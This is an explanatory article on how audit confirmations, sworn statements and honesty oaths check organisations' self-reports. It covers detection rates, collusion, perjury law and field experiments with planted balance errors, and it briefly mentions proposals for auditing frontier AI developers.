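# Third-party attestation as a check on what organisations say about their funding, compliance and safety

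## What is third-party attestation, and how is its reliability measured?

Third-party attestation is a check on what people and organisations say about themselves, in which someone other than the claimant formally states that the claim is true. Auditors, lenders and regulators rely on it, and researchers have proposed similar checks for the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

A bank balance is the simplest case. A company writes in its accounts that it held $10 million at a certain bank on 31 December. The company could alter a bank statement before showing it to its auditor, so the auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2310* (2023) requires auditors either to confirm cash held by third parties or to look at the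 third party's records directly, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

The Office of Consumer Credit Commissioner, a Texas regulator of lenders, uses a version of this one-page form, the *Standard Form to Confirm Account Balance Information with Financial Institutions* (2025). The company lists its deposits and loans and signs. A bank officer then signs below to confirm that the figures match the bank's records, and notes any that do not. The officer also states that no other accounts have come to the bank's attention, but that the bank has not made a comprehensive search for them.

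### The main terms

The company's statement about its own bank balance is a self-report. The bank is a counterparty, meaning it is the other party to the relationship and has first-hand knowledge of that part of the company's affairs. The bank's reply to the auditor about this one item is a confirmation, and a reply that differs from the self-report is an exception.

Attestation is a broader term than certification. It covers any formal statement by someone other than the claimant, such as a bank, a donor or a testing laboratory, that a claim is true. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary for testing and certification, uses the term a little differently. There, an attestation is a statement that something has met specified requirements, and a manufacturer can issue one about its own product. ISO and IEC call that a declaration. When a third party issues the statement about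 a product, a process or an organisation, they call it certification. A certifier therefore has to judge whether something meets a set of written requirements, while the bank only compares two figures.

ISO/IEC also define third parties narrowly. A third party must be independent of whoever provides the thing under review and must have no interest in it as a user. A customer who checks a supplier is therefore a second party, and quite a few counterparties would fail to qualify as third parties for the same reason. The customer knows what it bought because it took part in the deal, but taking part may also give it an interest in the result of the check.

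An auditor collects several kinds of evidence and gives an opinion on the whole. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists confirmation as one kind, alongside inspecting documents, watching procedures, questioning staff and redoing calculations. Evaluation is a looser term than audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent review of leading AI developers, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations operating them. The paper reserves "verification" for finding out whether a specific claim is true. An evaluator can therefore test a model when nobody has claimed anything about it, but the result bears on a self-report only if the developer has said something that the test could contradict.

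### Existence, amount and completeness

When the company reports its $10 million, it implies that the account exists, that the balance is $10 million and, since financial statements are meant to be complete, that it has no undisclosed accounts or loans. Auditors call these claims existence, valuation and completeness.

The bank can settle the first two from its own ledger, at least for cash. The amount is harder to settle for debts. A customer can confirm that it owes the company $1 million, but the debt is worth that much only if the customer will pay. In *The Confirmation Process*, a standard it has since replaced, the PCAOB told auditors that letters to customers are likely to work better for existence than for valuation or completeness.

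Completeness is much harder, because the auditor has to know whom to ask and usually picks respondents from the company's own books. Suppose the company also has a $6 million loan from a second bank and has kept it out of those books. The auditor has no reason to write to the second bank, and the first bank reports that everything agrees. The accounts are false even though every respondent answered honestly. The American accountants' institute, which approved the bank form jointly with two banking bodies, cautions users of the *Standard Form* that it does not serve to discover information missing from the request (AICPA, 2020).

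A partial remedy is for auditors to choose respondents from a list that does not depend on the suspect entries. In the older standard, the PCAOB suggested that an auditor looking for unrecorded debts might start from the list of all the company's vendors rather than from the amounts the company admits to owing. A supplier with a recorded balance of zero may then reply that the company owes it $200,000. In AS 2310, the PCAOB still includes the completeness of debts among the things that a well-designed confirmation can support. But auditors using this method will miss a lender whose name appears nowhere in the company's files, unless lenders report independently to a central body, as banks and employers do to tax authorities.

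A confirmation can therefore catch invented items more easily than omitted ones. If a company invents assets to look rich, the supposed holder of those assets can deny them. But a company can hide debts, or a think tank can hide a donor, by leaving them out. The same difficulty arises with AI developers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of establishing that a developer has disclosed all its relevant systems, decision processes and training runs (the computations that produce or change a model's parameters).

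### Four conditions for a useful answer

Even for claims about existence and amount, a reply is useful only if the third party knows the fact, is free to speak, has no reason to lie, and can be reached without going through the organisation making the claim.

Most employees of a large bank know nothing about a given client, and a guarantee that one manager agreed to orally may not appear in any ledger. The PCAOB therefore advised auditors to send questions about guarantees to the official who handles the client or knows about the arrangement. It also warned that some respondents can confirm a single transaction but not a total, because of how they keep their records. Even respondents who could look up the answer may not bother. If the form arrives with the balance already filled in, they can sign it without reading it. A blank form guards against this by requiring the respondent to supply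 the figure, but it gets fewer replies.

A third party often needs the claimant's permission to answer an auditor's questions. When a bank's auditors use the electronic service Confirmation.com to ask the Federal Reserve about that bank's accounts, the Federal Reserve may answer only if it already has the bank's signed release on file. Wells Fargo tells auditors, on its form for re-verifying consumer accounts, that privacy laws limit it to confirming the ownership and the balance. Confidentiality clauses in commercial contracts can also restrict what a third party may disclose. If a claimant withholds permission, the auditor has grounds for suspicion but still lacks the information requested.

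A third party may also have an incentive to mislead the auditor, or be under pressure to do so. For example, a customer may depend on the company for credit, or a supplier may belong to the chief executive's brother. In AS 2310, the PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider anything they know about a respondent's bias. Putting the reply under oath is one way to change the respondent's incentives, since lying could lead to prosecution, but it doesn't correct for a respondent's lack of knowledge.

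A claimant who handles the letters between the auditor and a third party can rewrite them, so under AS 2310 the auditor chooses the items, sends the requests and receives the replies directly. A reply from an unexpected address counts as a warning that someone may have intercepted or altered it.

Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, shows what can happen when these last two conditions fail. Its auditor, Deloitte, had received confirmations of the company's cash. In May 2011 Deloitte went back to the banks, and according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011) it appears to have approached their headquarters rather than the local branches that had sent the earlier confirmations. Company officials stopped the exercise within hours and told the banks that Deloitte was not the auditor. By then Deloitte had learned enough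 to resign. In its resignation letter, published by the accounting news site Going Concern, Deloitte reported that bank staff had no record of certain transactions and that earlier confirmation replies were said to be false. An auditor cannot tell from a false reply alone whether a bank employee lied or an outsider forged the bank's signature.

### How much a reply should change one's mind

Each of these failures makes a false claim more likely to pass, and so lowers the check's detection rate, which is the share of false claims it exposes. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that still produce an exception, for instance because a payment was in transit on the closing date.

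Neither number is the one that a reader of the accounts wants. The reader wants to know how likely the claim is to be false now that the reply has come back clean. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Write *p* for the share of claims that are false before anyone checks, *d* for the detection rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate. Then:

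P(claim false | no exception) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

The numerator is the share of all claims that are false but get a clean reply. The denominator is the share of all claims, true or false, that get a clean reply. When the reply is an exception, *d* replaces 1 − *d* and *a* replaces 1 − *a*.

Take 1,000 claims of which 10% are false, a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

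| | Exception | Clean reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| True claims | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All claims | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 claims with a clean reply, 60 are false, or about 6.6%. The check has lowered the chance of falsehood only from 10% to 6.6%, a small reduction for a procedure that many people would treat as conclusive. Exceptions are stronger evidence, since 40 of the 85 (about 47%) belong to false claims. Even so, a claim that draws an exception is slightly more likely to be true than false, so an auditor has to investigate it before drawing a conclusion.

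The result depends on all three inputs. With a detection rate of 90%, a clean reply would reduce the chance of falsehood to about 1.2%. If the detection rate were the same as the false-alarm rate, either reply would leave the chance at 10%, so the check would provide no information. Silence is weaker evidence than a clean reply. Auditors sometimes send "negative" requests, which ask the recipient to reply only if they disagree, so no answer may mean that the recipient agrees or that nobody opened the letter. Under AS 2310, the PCAOB does not accept negative requests alone as sufficient evidence.

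An obvious response to a weak check is to repeat it with other people. If three respondents answer independently and none reports a problem, the chance that the claim is false falls to about 2.7%. Each respondent detects 40% of false claims, so only about 22% of false claims get past all three.

Collusion, an agreement between the claimant and the respondents to give the same false account, removes most of that gain. Suppose that in half of the false cases the company has won over all three respondents, and that in the other half each honest respondent exposes the falsehood 80% of the time. A single request still has a detection rate of 40%, and one clean reply still leaves a 6.6% chance that the claim is false. Three clean replies now lower that chance only to about 6.1%, because nearly all the remaining false cases involve collusion, which more requests to the same kind of respondent would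 not expose. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. An auditor who suspects collusion does better to look for one respondent whom the company could not have reached than to send more letters to the people it suggests.

The 10% and the 40% are round numbers for illustration, but research on fraud has produced similar figures. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that on average 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud each year, and that in normal times only about a third of frauds come to light. That third includes frauds exposed by any route, from auditors to journalists, so it does not measure how effective confirmation letters are.

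Detection rates are hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that were never caught. Dyck and colleagues estimated the rate by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and the press all looked at them more closely. Three times as much fraud came to light at these companies as at others, Dyck explains in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. This implies that ordinary scrutiny exposes a third of frauds, or less if the extra scrutiny also missed some. The inference assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies to begin with, and the estimated detection rate ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 depending on the definition of fraud.

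Researchers who study a single kind of check can use other methods. They can plant false figures and count how many respondents object, which tests attention but reveals little about respondents who have agreed to lie. They can also examine what confirmations showed at the time of frauds that have since been exposed. This includes deliberate liars, but only those who were eventually caught.

### Detection and deterrence

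A check can also prevent false claims from being made. A finance director who knows that the auditor will write to the bank may decide not to invent the balance. This is deterrence, and it lowers *p* in the formula. Detection means exposing a false claim that somebody has already made, and improving it raises *d*.

Detection and deterrence are easy to confuse in data. If news of the check reduced the number of false claims in the example from 100 to 50, and the detection rate stayed at 40%, the auditor would catch 20 false claims instead of 40. The check would appear to have got worse if it were judged by the number caught, even though the number missed would have fallen from 60 to 30. It is just as possible to mistake deterrence for detection. A study that finds people report more honestly with a check than without one has measured deterrence. The check may never have caught anyone, as long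 as people believed that it might. Much of the research on oaths and on tax reporting has this design.

Claims about the benefits of outside review often rest on deterrence too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI developers who expect an independent review may invest earlier in stronger safeguards. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment for it. In AS 1105, the PCAOB treats the effect of being watched as a drawback, because employees may follow a procedure differently when an auditor is present. What the auditor sees is therefore good evidence only for that moment.

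Whether deterrence or detection matters more depends on who is relying on the check. A tax authority that deals with millions of people can settle for deterrence, because it cares about the total. An investor examining one company's accounts also needs detection. Deterrence may have made most companies honest, but it has already failed with any company that lied, so the investor's protection against that company depends on the detection rate.

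## Does putting a statement under oath make it more truthful?

People who answer audit confirmations do not normally swear to their replies, and neither the standard bank form nor AS 2310 calls for an oath. Adding one might make replies more truthful because respondents would fear prosecution, or because swearing would make them take the truth more seriously. Nearly all the experiments concern the second effect.

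### What counts as a sworn statement

Under the US statute *18 U.S.C. §1621. Perjury generally*, a person commits perjury by taking an oath that the law authorises and then wilfully stating something material that they do not believe to be true. Someone who gives a wrong figure in good faith does not commit perjury. "Material" means, roughly, that the falsehood could have influenced the decision at hand. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine.

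A true answer given under oath is not perjury, even if it misleads. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury and that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. Whoever drafts a sworn confirmation likewise has to word it so that the signer can't mislead with a true statement.

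Under *28 U.S. Code § 1746*, a written statement has the same force as one sworn before an official if its maker signs and dates it as true "under penalty of perjury". Prosecutors can charge the maker with perjury even if the law did not require a sworn statement, according to *Perjury Cases*, a page from an archived Department of Justice manual for federal prosecutors. But section 1746 applies only to matters that federal law requires or permits people to support with sworn evidence, so an auditor who simply adds the phrase to a private letter to a customer may not be liable for perjury.

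Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something material, with or without an oath, and the usual maximum is also five years. An oath therefore adds little to the penalty for lying in a report to a federal regulator. Some AI laws likewise penalise developers' false statements without requiring an oath.

Lying to a private auditor can also be a crime without an oath, for instance as part of a fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, forbids directors and officers of listed companies to mislead their auditors. The rule also covers anyone acting under their direction, which the SEC has said can include a customer or supplier who returns a false confirmation.

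In Britain, section 501 of the Companies Act 2006 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give a company's auditor materially misleading information, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. The offence doesn't require an oath, and recklessness is enough, whereas American prosecutors in a perjury case must show that the speaker did not believe the statement. But the British offence mainly covers people inside the company and its subsidiaries, so it usually doesn't apply to an independent customer who sends the auditor a false reply.

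### When a lie pays

The argument for deterrence treats the respondent as someone who weighs a gain against a risk. Such a person lies when

*G* > *q* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from the lie, *q* is the probability of conviction, and *L* is the loss that a conviction would bring, counting prison and a ruined career as well as any fine. An oath deters only if it makes *q* or *L* larger than it would be for the same lie told without one.

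Suppose a company has invented a $2 million debt and offers a manager at the supposed customer $50,000 to confirm it. Suppose also that the manager would regard a conviction as a $1 million loss. The manager can then expect to gain by lying if the chance of conviction is below 5%.

A conviction requires someone to discover the lie, a prosecutor to bring charges and a court to find the manager guilty. This example assumes that one lie in three comes to light, in line with the estimate by Dyck and colleagues for corporate fraud in normal times. If prosecutors charge 10% of the liars who are found out and courts convict 75% of those charged, the chance of conviction is 2.5%. The expected penalty is then $25,000, and the manager takes the money. If a sworn reply made the case easier to bring, so that prosecutors charged 25% instead, the chance would rise to 6.25% and the expected penalty to $62,500.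 Under oath, the manager would therefore refuse unless the company raised its offer.

An oath would do less to deter a chief executive whose shares will lose $20 million in value if the truth comes out. Even if the executive regarded conviction as a $100 million loss, the same 6.25% chance of conviction would make the expected loss from lying only $6.25 million. This is a reason to put the counterparty under oath as well as the claimant, since an outsider usually has much less to gain from lying.

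Apart from the one in three, these probabilities are invented, and counts of perjury charges would not be enough to estimate the real ones. Charges may be rare because few people lie, because lies are hard to discover, or because prosecutors prefer to charge the underlying fraud. The Department of Justice's manual does suggest that declarations under section 1746 seldom lead to contested prosecutions. It describes the case law on them as "extremely limited" and mostly about whether a party could submit such a declaration. Respondents act on the risk they perceive, so a manager who wrongly believes that perjurers usually go to prison will behave as if *q* were high.

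### Experiments with honesty oaths

An oath might also work on people who expect no punishment. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, tested this with a two-player game. A computer rolled a die and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported a number to the receiver, truthfully or not. The receiver picked a number, and both players' payments depended on whether it matched the roll. Only the sender knew what those payments were.

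The experiment had 240 senders in four groups of 60, and each sender made four decisions with different payments. In two of the groups, the researchers asked senders beforehand to sign a "solemn oath", swearing on their honour to tell the truth throughout. Senders were free to refuse and did not yet know what the experiment was about, but 115 of the 120 signed. Half the senders read instructions that described the game neutrally, while the other half read that they could either tell the truth or lie.

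The table gives the percentage of decisions in which senders lied.

| Effect of the lie | Neutral wording, no oath | Neutral wording, oath | "Lie" named, no oath | "Lie" named, oath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender gains, receiver loses | 41.7 | 36.7 | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Both gain | 68.3 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| Sender loses, receiver gains | 13.3 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Both lose | 13.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
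| All decisions | 34.2 | 30.4 | 25.4 | 17.1 |

When the instructions used neutral wording, the oath made no statistically significant difference to lying. When they explicitly mentioned lying, the oath cut lies from 25.4% to 17.1% of decisions, about a third, and the number of senders who never lied rose from 14 to 32 out of 60. Together, the oath and the change of wording cut overall lying by half. In follow-up sessions where each person made a single decision, the oath reduced lying under the neutral wording too.

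Jacquemet and colleagues also timed the decisions. Under the neutral wording, senders who lied took a median of 37 seconds if they had signed the oath and 31 seconds if they had not. The researchers infer that these senders knew they were lying but thought the game allowed it. An employee who regards a favourable balance confirmation as a routine courtesy to a client might reason the same way.

The stakes were tiny compared with a bribe or a collapsing share price. A selfish lie earned the sender 21 units instead of 20 and cost the receiver five. In a related experiment, reported in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath made future managers more truthful when a lie would hurt the other player, but did little or nothing when both players would gain from it. A company and a customer who agree on a false confirmation also both gain, but their lie harms investors, and the experiment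 included no third party who could be harmed.

An oath's effect also depends on the kind of liar. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2020), in *Who'll stop lying under oath?*, used games in which people earned money and then declared it for tax. The oath reduced the number of people who lied some of the time but not the number who lied habitually. If that holds outside the laboratory, an oath will improve the answers of respondents who might shade the truth but have little effect on determined fraudsters.

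Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, reports for the British Psychological Society on a far larger study, which compared oaths with different wording. Janis Zickfeld of Aarhus University and colleagues recruited more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money from online tasks and then declared their income, on which they owed 35% tax. They could under-report it without repercussions. Some made one of 21 oaths, and a control group made none.

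About a quarter of all participants under-reported their income. Of the 21 oaths tested, ten improved honesty and 11 had no effect. Dishonesty cost 21% of the tax due in the control group and 11.6% with the most effective oath, a plain promise to be honest when reporting income from the specific task. Statements about being an honest person, or about honesty fostering trust in society, had no measurable effect. Typing out the most effective oath worked better than ticking a box, but it made little difference whether people swore before the tasks or just before declaring their income. According to Young, the research team believe the specific wording made lies harder for participants to justify to themselves.

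The measured effect of the best oath is probably slightly too high, because the top performer among 21 is likely to have benefited from chance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven preregistered studies, found a smaller effect. Oaths reduced dishonesty by 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to lowering the odds of a dishonest answer by about a fifth. In one of the seven studies, people who took the oath were more dishonest.

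The oaths in these experiments were promises that carried no risk of prosecution, so the results don't directly measure the effect of perjury law. A legal threat might make a promise much more effective, or it might have no effect on people who expect never to be caught. The practical lesson for auditors is mostly about wording, since "I have compared this balance with our ledger and it agrees" is likely to encourage more honesty than "I affirm my commitment to integrity".

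### Signing at the top of the form

For several years the best-known finding in this field was that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration before filling in a form rather than after. Shu, Mazar and colleagues published it in 2012 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. It appealed to governments because moving a signature box costs almost nothing.

In the first of the three studies, 101 students solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) reports that 79% of those who signed at the bottom exaggerated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Those who signed at the top also claimed less for travel expenses, an average of $5.27 against $9.62. The second study was a similar experiment with 60 students. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer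 reported their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported higher mileage.

Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, could not reproduce the result. The team, which included all five original researchers, ran six studies with 5,794 participants in total. The last study repeated the first 2012 experiment with 1,235 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Where people signed made no significant difference to how many cheated, how much they cheated, or what expenses they claimed. The team later reported some errors in this paper to the journal and asked for a correction, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*.

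Kristal and colleagues also pointed out that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which should not happen when researchers assign thousands of customers at random. In 2021 the blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the data, and PNAS retracted the 2012 paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

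Uri and colleagues, who run the blog Data Colada, also found problems with the first student experiment in the paper about dishonesty. Rows in its spreadsheet were out of order, and a hidden file in which Excel stores the order of its calculations indicated that someone had moved participants from one group to another by hand. The eight suspicious rows showed a very large effect in the predicted direction. Uri and colleagues concluded that two different people had independently faked data for two studies in the same paper.

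The retraction concerns where people sign, and there is little evidence on whether signing helps at all. *Collective Honesty?* compared a signature at the top with no signature, and found that 2 of 20 people exaggerated their results when they signed, compared with 9 of 23 when they did not. These samples are too small to support much of a conclusion. Kristal and colleagues mention two experiments, one of them from the retracted paper, in which a signature at the bottom did no better than no signature.

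The mock tax form also lacked an important phrase, "Under penalties of perjury", which begins the declaration on a real American income tax return. Participants made a similar declaration that their return was correct to the best of their "knowledge and belief".

### The sworn statements of 2002

On 27 June 2002, two days after the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed a huge accounting fraud, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance officers of 947 large American companies to state under oath that, to the best of their knowledge, their companies' recent financial reports contained no material falsehood or omission. Those who could not do so had to explain why, also under oath.

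Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), found no unusual movement in share prices, whether or not executives had certified on time. They concluded that investors could already tell the sounder companies from the others. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose when their executives certified. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from an oath there. Share prices reflect what investors believed, so neither study shows whether executives became more truthful. A simple comparison of accounts before and after 2002 would not show it either, because Congress tightened many other rules that July with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

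At least one of the sworn statements was false. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, certified its accounts under oath in August 2002. The following March, the SEC accused the company of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion. All five people who had served as its finance chief pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Despite Scrushy's oath, prosecutors still had to prove that he knew the accounts were false. His lawyers argued that these subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although a judge in a civil case later held him liable.

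The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made certification by executives permanent. These certifications are not sworn, yet an executive who wilfully signs a false one faces up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for perjury.

### Refusals, proof and honest mistakes

An oath can change who replies as well as what they say. A respondent who would sign an ordinary form may send a sworn one to a lawyer, who may advise against answering. In the experiment by Jacquemet and colleagues, almost everyone signed the oath, but they had nothing to fear from signing.

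Refusals are informative if liars refuse more often than honest people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that 30% of people asked to confirm a false claim under oath refuse, compared with 10% of those asked to confirm a true one. The auditor receives 120 refusals, of which 30 concern false claims, so a refusal raises the chance that a claim is false from 10% to 25%. The other 90 refusals come from cautious respondents who would otherwise have given accurate replies. Because ordinary confirmations often go unanswered already, requiring an oath could do more harm than good for routine balances but be more useful for a few large or suspicious items.

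A sworn statement is also useful after the event, even if the oath did not make anyone more honest. It ties a named person to a specific claim on a specific date, which makes it harder to blame a clerk or a misunderstanding. A perjury prosecutor does not have to show that anyone relied on the lie or lost money by it, but a defrauded investor suing for damages usually does. Courts can also compel reluctant people to give sworn evidence, as in *Musk v. OpenAI*, whereas an auditor can only ask.

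An oath cannot supply knowledge that the respondent lacks, so a bank employee who has never heard of a colleague's oral guarantee can honestly swear that none exists. The words "to the best of my knowledge" make this limit explicit, but they can also give a respondent a reason not to look very hard. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking respondents to swear also to which records they examined, for which dates, and which colleagues they asked. A respondent who has not checked would then have to admit it or lie deliberately.

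## How often do confirmation letters catch false accounts?

When researchers sent customers deliberately wrong figures to confirm, between 17% and 59% of the customers reported the error. These customers had no reason to lie, so they missed errors mostly through carelessness or poor records. The experiments did not test forgery or collusion, which can make a false balance even harder to catch.

### From sample to reply

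Suppose a wholesaler's books show that 800 customers owe it a total of $5 million. Its auditor usually writes to only some of them, perhaps the 30 largest and a random selection of the rest. AS 2310 requires the auditor to choose the accounts, because a company with something to hide could otherwise offer only genuine ones. The auditor then has to find someone at each selected customer who knows the balance, and check the address.

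Auditors can send confirmation requests by post, by email or through an online service that passes messages between them and respondents. Many American banks now answer only through such a service, according to the release in which the PCAOB (2023) adopted the new standard. Before using one, the auditor must find out how the service prevents interception and whether its safeguards work. The auditor must also check that the company being audited cannot override those safeguards, as it might if it owned part of the service.

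The customer has to reply in writing, directly to the auditor. If the reply goes to the wholesaler by mistake, the auditor asks the customer to send it again, and treats the request as unanswered if the customer doesn't. The auditor handles a spoken reply the same way. The PCAOB turned down a suggestion to make an exception for recorded video calls, although auditors may use a recording as supporting evidence.

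Some replies will disagree with the books. The wholesaler may have recorded a debt of $48,000 when the customer says $41,000. Most such discrepancies come from differences in timing, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The customer may have sent a $7,000 cheque on 30 December that the wholesaler entered on 3 January. The auditor can check this against the bank record. If the discrepancy remains unexplained, the auditor has to decide whether the accounts are wrong, the company's controls are weak, or both. An unexplained error in the sample also suggests there are others among the accounts the auditor did not sample.

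If a customer does not answer, the auditor sends a reminder and then looks for other evidence. The PCAOB suggests checking whether the customer later paid the specific invoices, or examining shipping documents, purchase orders and signed contracts. A later payment is usually the best evidence, because a dishonest company can forge a purchase order more easily than it can fake a customer's payment.

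### Positive, negative and blank requests

Besides the negative and blank forms, auditors use positive requests, which state a figure and ask the customer to reply whether or not it is right. They also use multiple-choice requests, which list the balance in the books alongside one or more wrong balances. Negative requests spare the auditor from chasing hundreds of routine answers.

The forms differ most when the customer doesn't bother to check their records. Such a customer may sign a positive request or throw a negative one away, and in both cases the auditor takes the balance as agreed. A blank request gives no figure to agree to, so the customer will probably not reply, but the auditor then knows that the evidence is missing.

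### Experiments with planted errors

Much of the direct evidence comes from five field experiments in the 1960s and 1970s. Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, reviewed the first four and ran the fifth.

Davis, Neter and Palmer had customers of a large Minnesota bank compare the balance and a code number on a second copy of their bank statement with the original. The researchers had changed the code number on some copies. Later researchers altered the balances instead. Sauls overstated the loans of 30 bank customers by about 10%, or $120 on average. Hubbard and Bullington ran their test at a fuel distributor that mainly supplied homes, where a company officer made each error look like a typing mistake. Warren altered loan and savings balances at a credit union for university staff.

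In the table, a dash marks a figure that Yeary's review does not give.

| Experiment | Recipients | Planted error | Form | Replied | Reported the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) | Bank customers | Wrong code number | Positive | 91% | 59% |
| Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) | Bank customers | Wrong code number | Negative | — | 44% |
| Sauls (1969) | 30 bank borrowers | Debt about 10% too high | Positive | 43% | 43% |
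| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | Debt about 4% too high | Positive | — | 51% |
| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | Debt about 6% too low | Positive | — | 46% |
| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | Debt about 3% too high | Negative | — | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | Debt about 2% too low | Negative | — | 35% |
| Warren (1973) | Credit union members | Balance wrong by 5% or 10% | Positive | — | 29% |
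| Warren (1973) | Credit union members | Balance wrong by 5% or 10% | Negative | — | 17% |
| Yeary (1975) | 136 store customers | Debt wrong by 5% or 20% | Positive | 77% | 46% |
| Yeary (1975) | 136 store customers | Debt wrong by 5% or 20% | Negative | 20% | 19% |

The last column counts an unanswered request as a miss. That is fair for negative requests, but it understates the value of positive ones, because an unanswered positive request leads the auditor to look for other evidence. All 17 of the errors that Sauls's borrowers missed were in positive requests that went unanswered. The auditor is worse off when a customer replies but overlooks the error, as about a third of the customers who received a positive request at the Minnesota bank did.

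### What happened at the clothing store

Yeary worked with a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, whose credit customers owed it $73 on average. A local accounting firm let him use its name and address, so the confirmation requests looked like part of an ordinary audit. Half of the altered balances were wrong by about 5% and half by about 20%, some too high and some too low. Two customers became so anxious about the supposed errors that they had to be told about the experiment early, and Yeary left them out of the results.

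| Request | Sent | Gave or confirmed the right balance | Gave or confirmed a wrong balance | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct balance | 70 | 57 | 0 | 13 |
| Positive, wrong balance | 136 | 63 | 42 | 31 |
| Negative, wrong balance | 136 | 26 | 1 | 109 |
| Blank | 70 | 38 | 8 | 24 |

Of the 105 customers who answered a positive request containing a wrong balance, 42 agreed that the balance was correct. If 10% of the store's balances had been wrong to begin with, Bayes' rule implies that a signed agreement would have lowered the chance of error to about 4%. No reply to a positive request would have raised it to 12%, and no reply to a negative request would have lowered it only to about 8%, even if customers never dispute a correct balance.

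Reminders produced more replies, but the extra replies were less reliable. Yeary sent a second positive request to customers who had not answered the first. Among customers sent a wrong balance, 50 of the 70 who answered the first request reported the error, compared with 13 of the 35 who answered only after the second. Yeary did not analyse these counts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who reports a high response rate after several reminders may therefore have weaker evidence than the rate suggests.

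*An Investigation of Confirmation Response Timing* (Caster and Sriram, 1996) looked for similar patterns in data from an earlier field experiment and found that customers with more transactions took longer to answer. Some late replies may therefore come from people whose accounts are harder to check, as well as from people who don't care.

The blank forms may have worked slightly better than the positive ones. Customers who received them never saw the store's figure, so an error in the store's books could not have influenced their answers. About 54% supplied the right balance, compared with 46% who corrected a wrong balance on a positive form, but the samples are too small to show that the difference is real. Blank forms also make more work for the auditor. A third went unanswered, and 8 of the 46 figures that customers supplied were wrong, each of which would have looked like an error in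 the store's books.

Customers filling in a blank form are much more accurate if they consult their records. In a study published in 1968, Maynes asked members of a credit union for their savings balances. Of those asked to check their records, 85% came within 1% of the true figure, compared with 49% of those asked not to check. Yeary recommended positive forms for companies with good internal controls, and blank forms where the auditor suspects that many balances are wrong.

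### Which errors customers let pass

A customer who owes $100 has more reason to object to a bill for $120 than to one for $80. Researchers call this directional bias. The bias is reversed for savings, because a depositor loses money if the bank records too low a balance.

This bias often helps the auditor. A company that wants to look richer will overstate what its customers owe, and a bank that wants to look less indebted will understate what it owes to depositors. In both cases the false figure is bad for the person who receives the request. But a company may understate its assets, for instance to reduce its tax bill or to save profit for a worse year. Its customers would then have to volunteer that they owe more than the auditor thinks.

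The evidence is mixed on whether people report more of the errors that go against their own interests. Warren found that they did. Hubbard and Bullington found differences in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. Among customers who received positive requests in Yeary's experiment, 49% of those shown a balance that was too high corrected it, compared with 44% of those shown one that was too low. With negative requests, 13 of the 68 customers in each group corrected the balance.

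Groups of that size could reveal only a large bias. With positive requests, the gap would have had to reach roughly 14 to 17 percentage points, depending on the test, to be statistically significant. *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008) lists directional bias among the main barriers to effective confirmation, along with low response rates and respondents' mistakes. The bias is probably real, but in these experiments it mattered less than the large number of people who missed errors in either direction.

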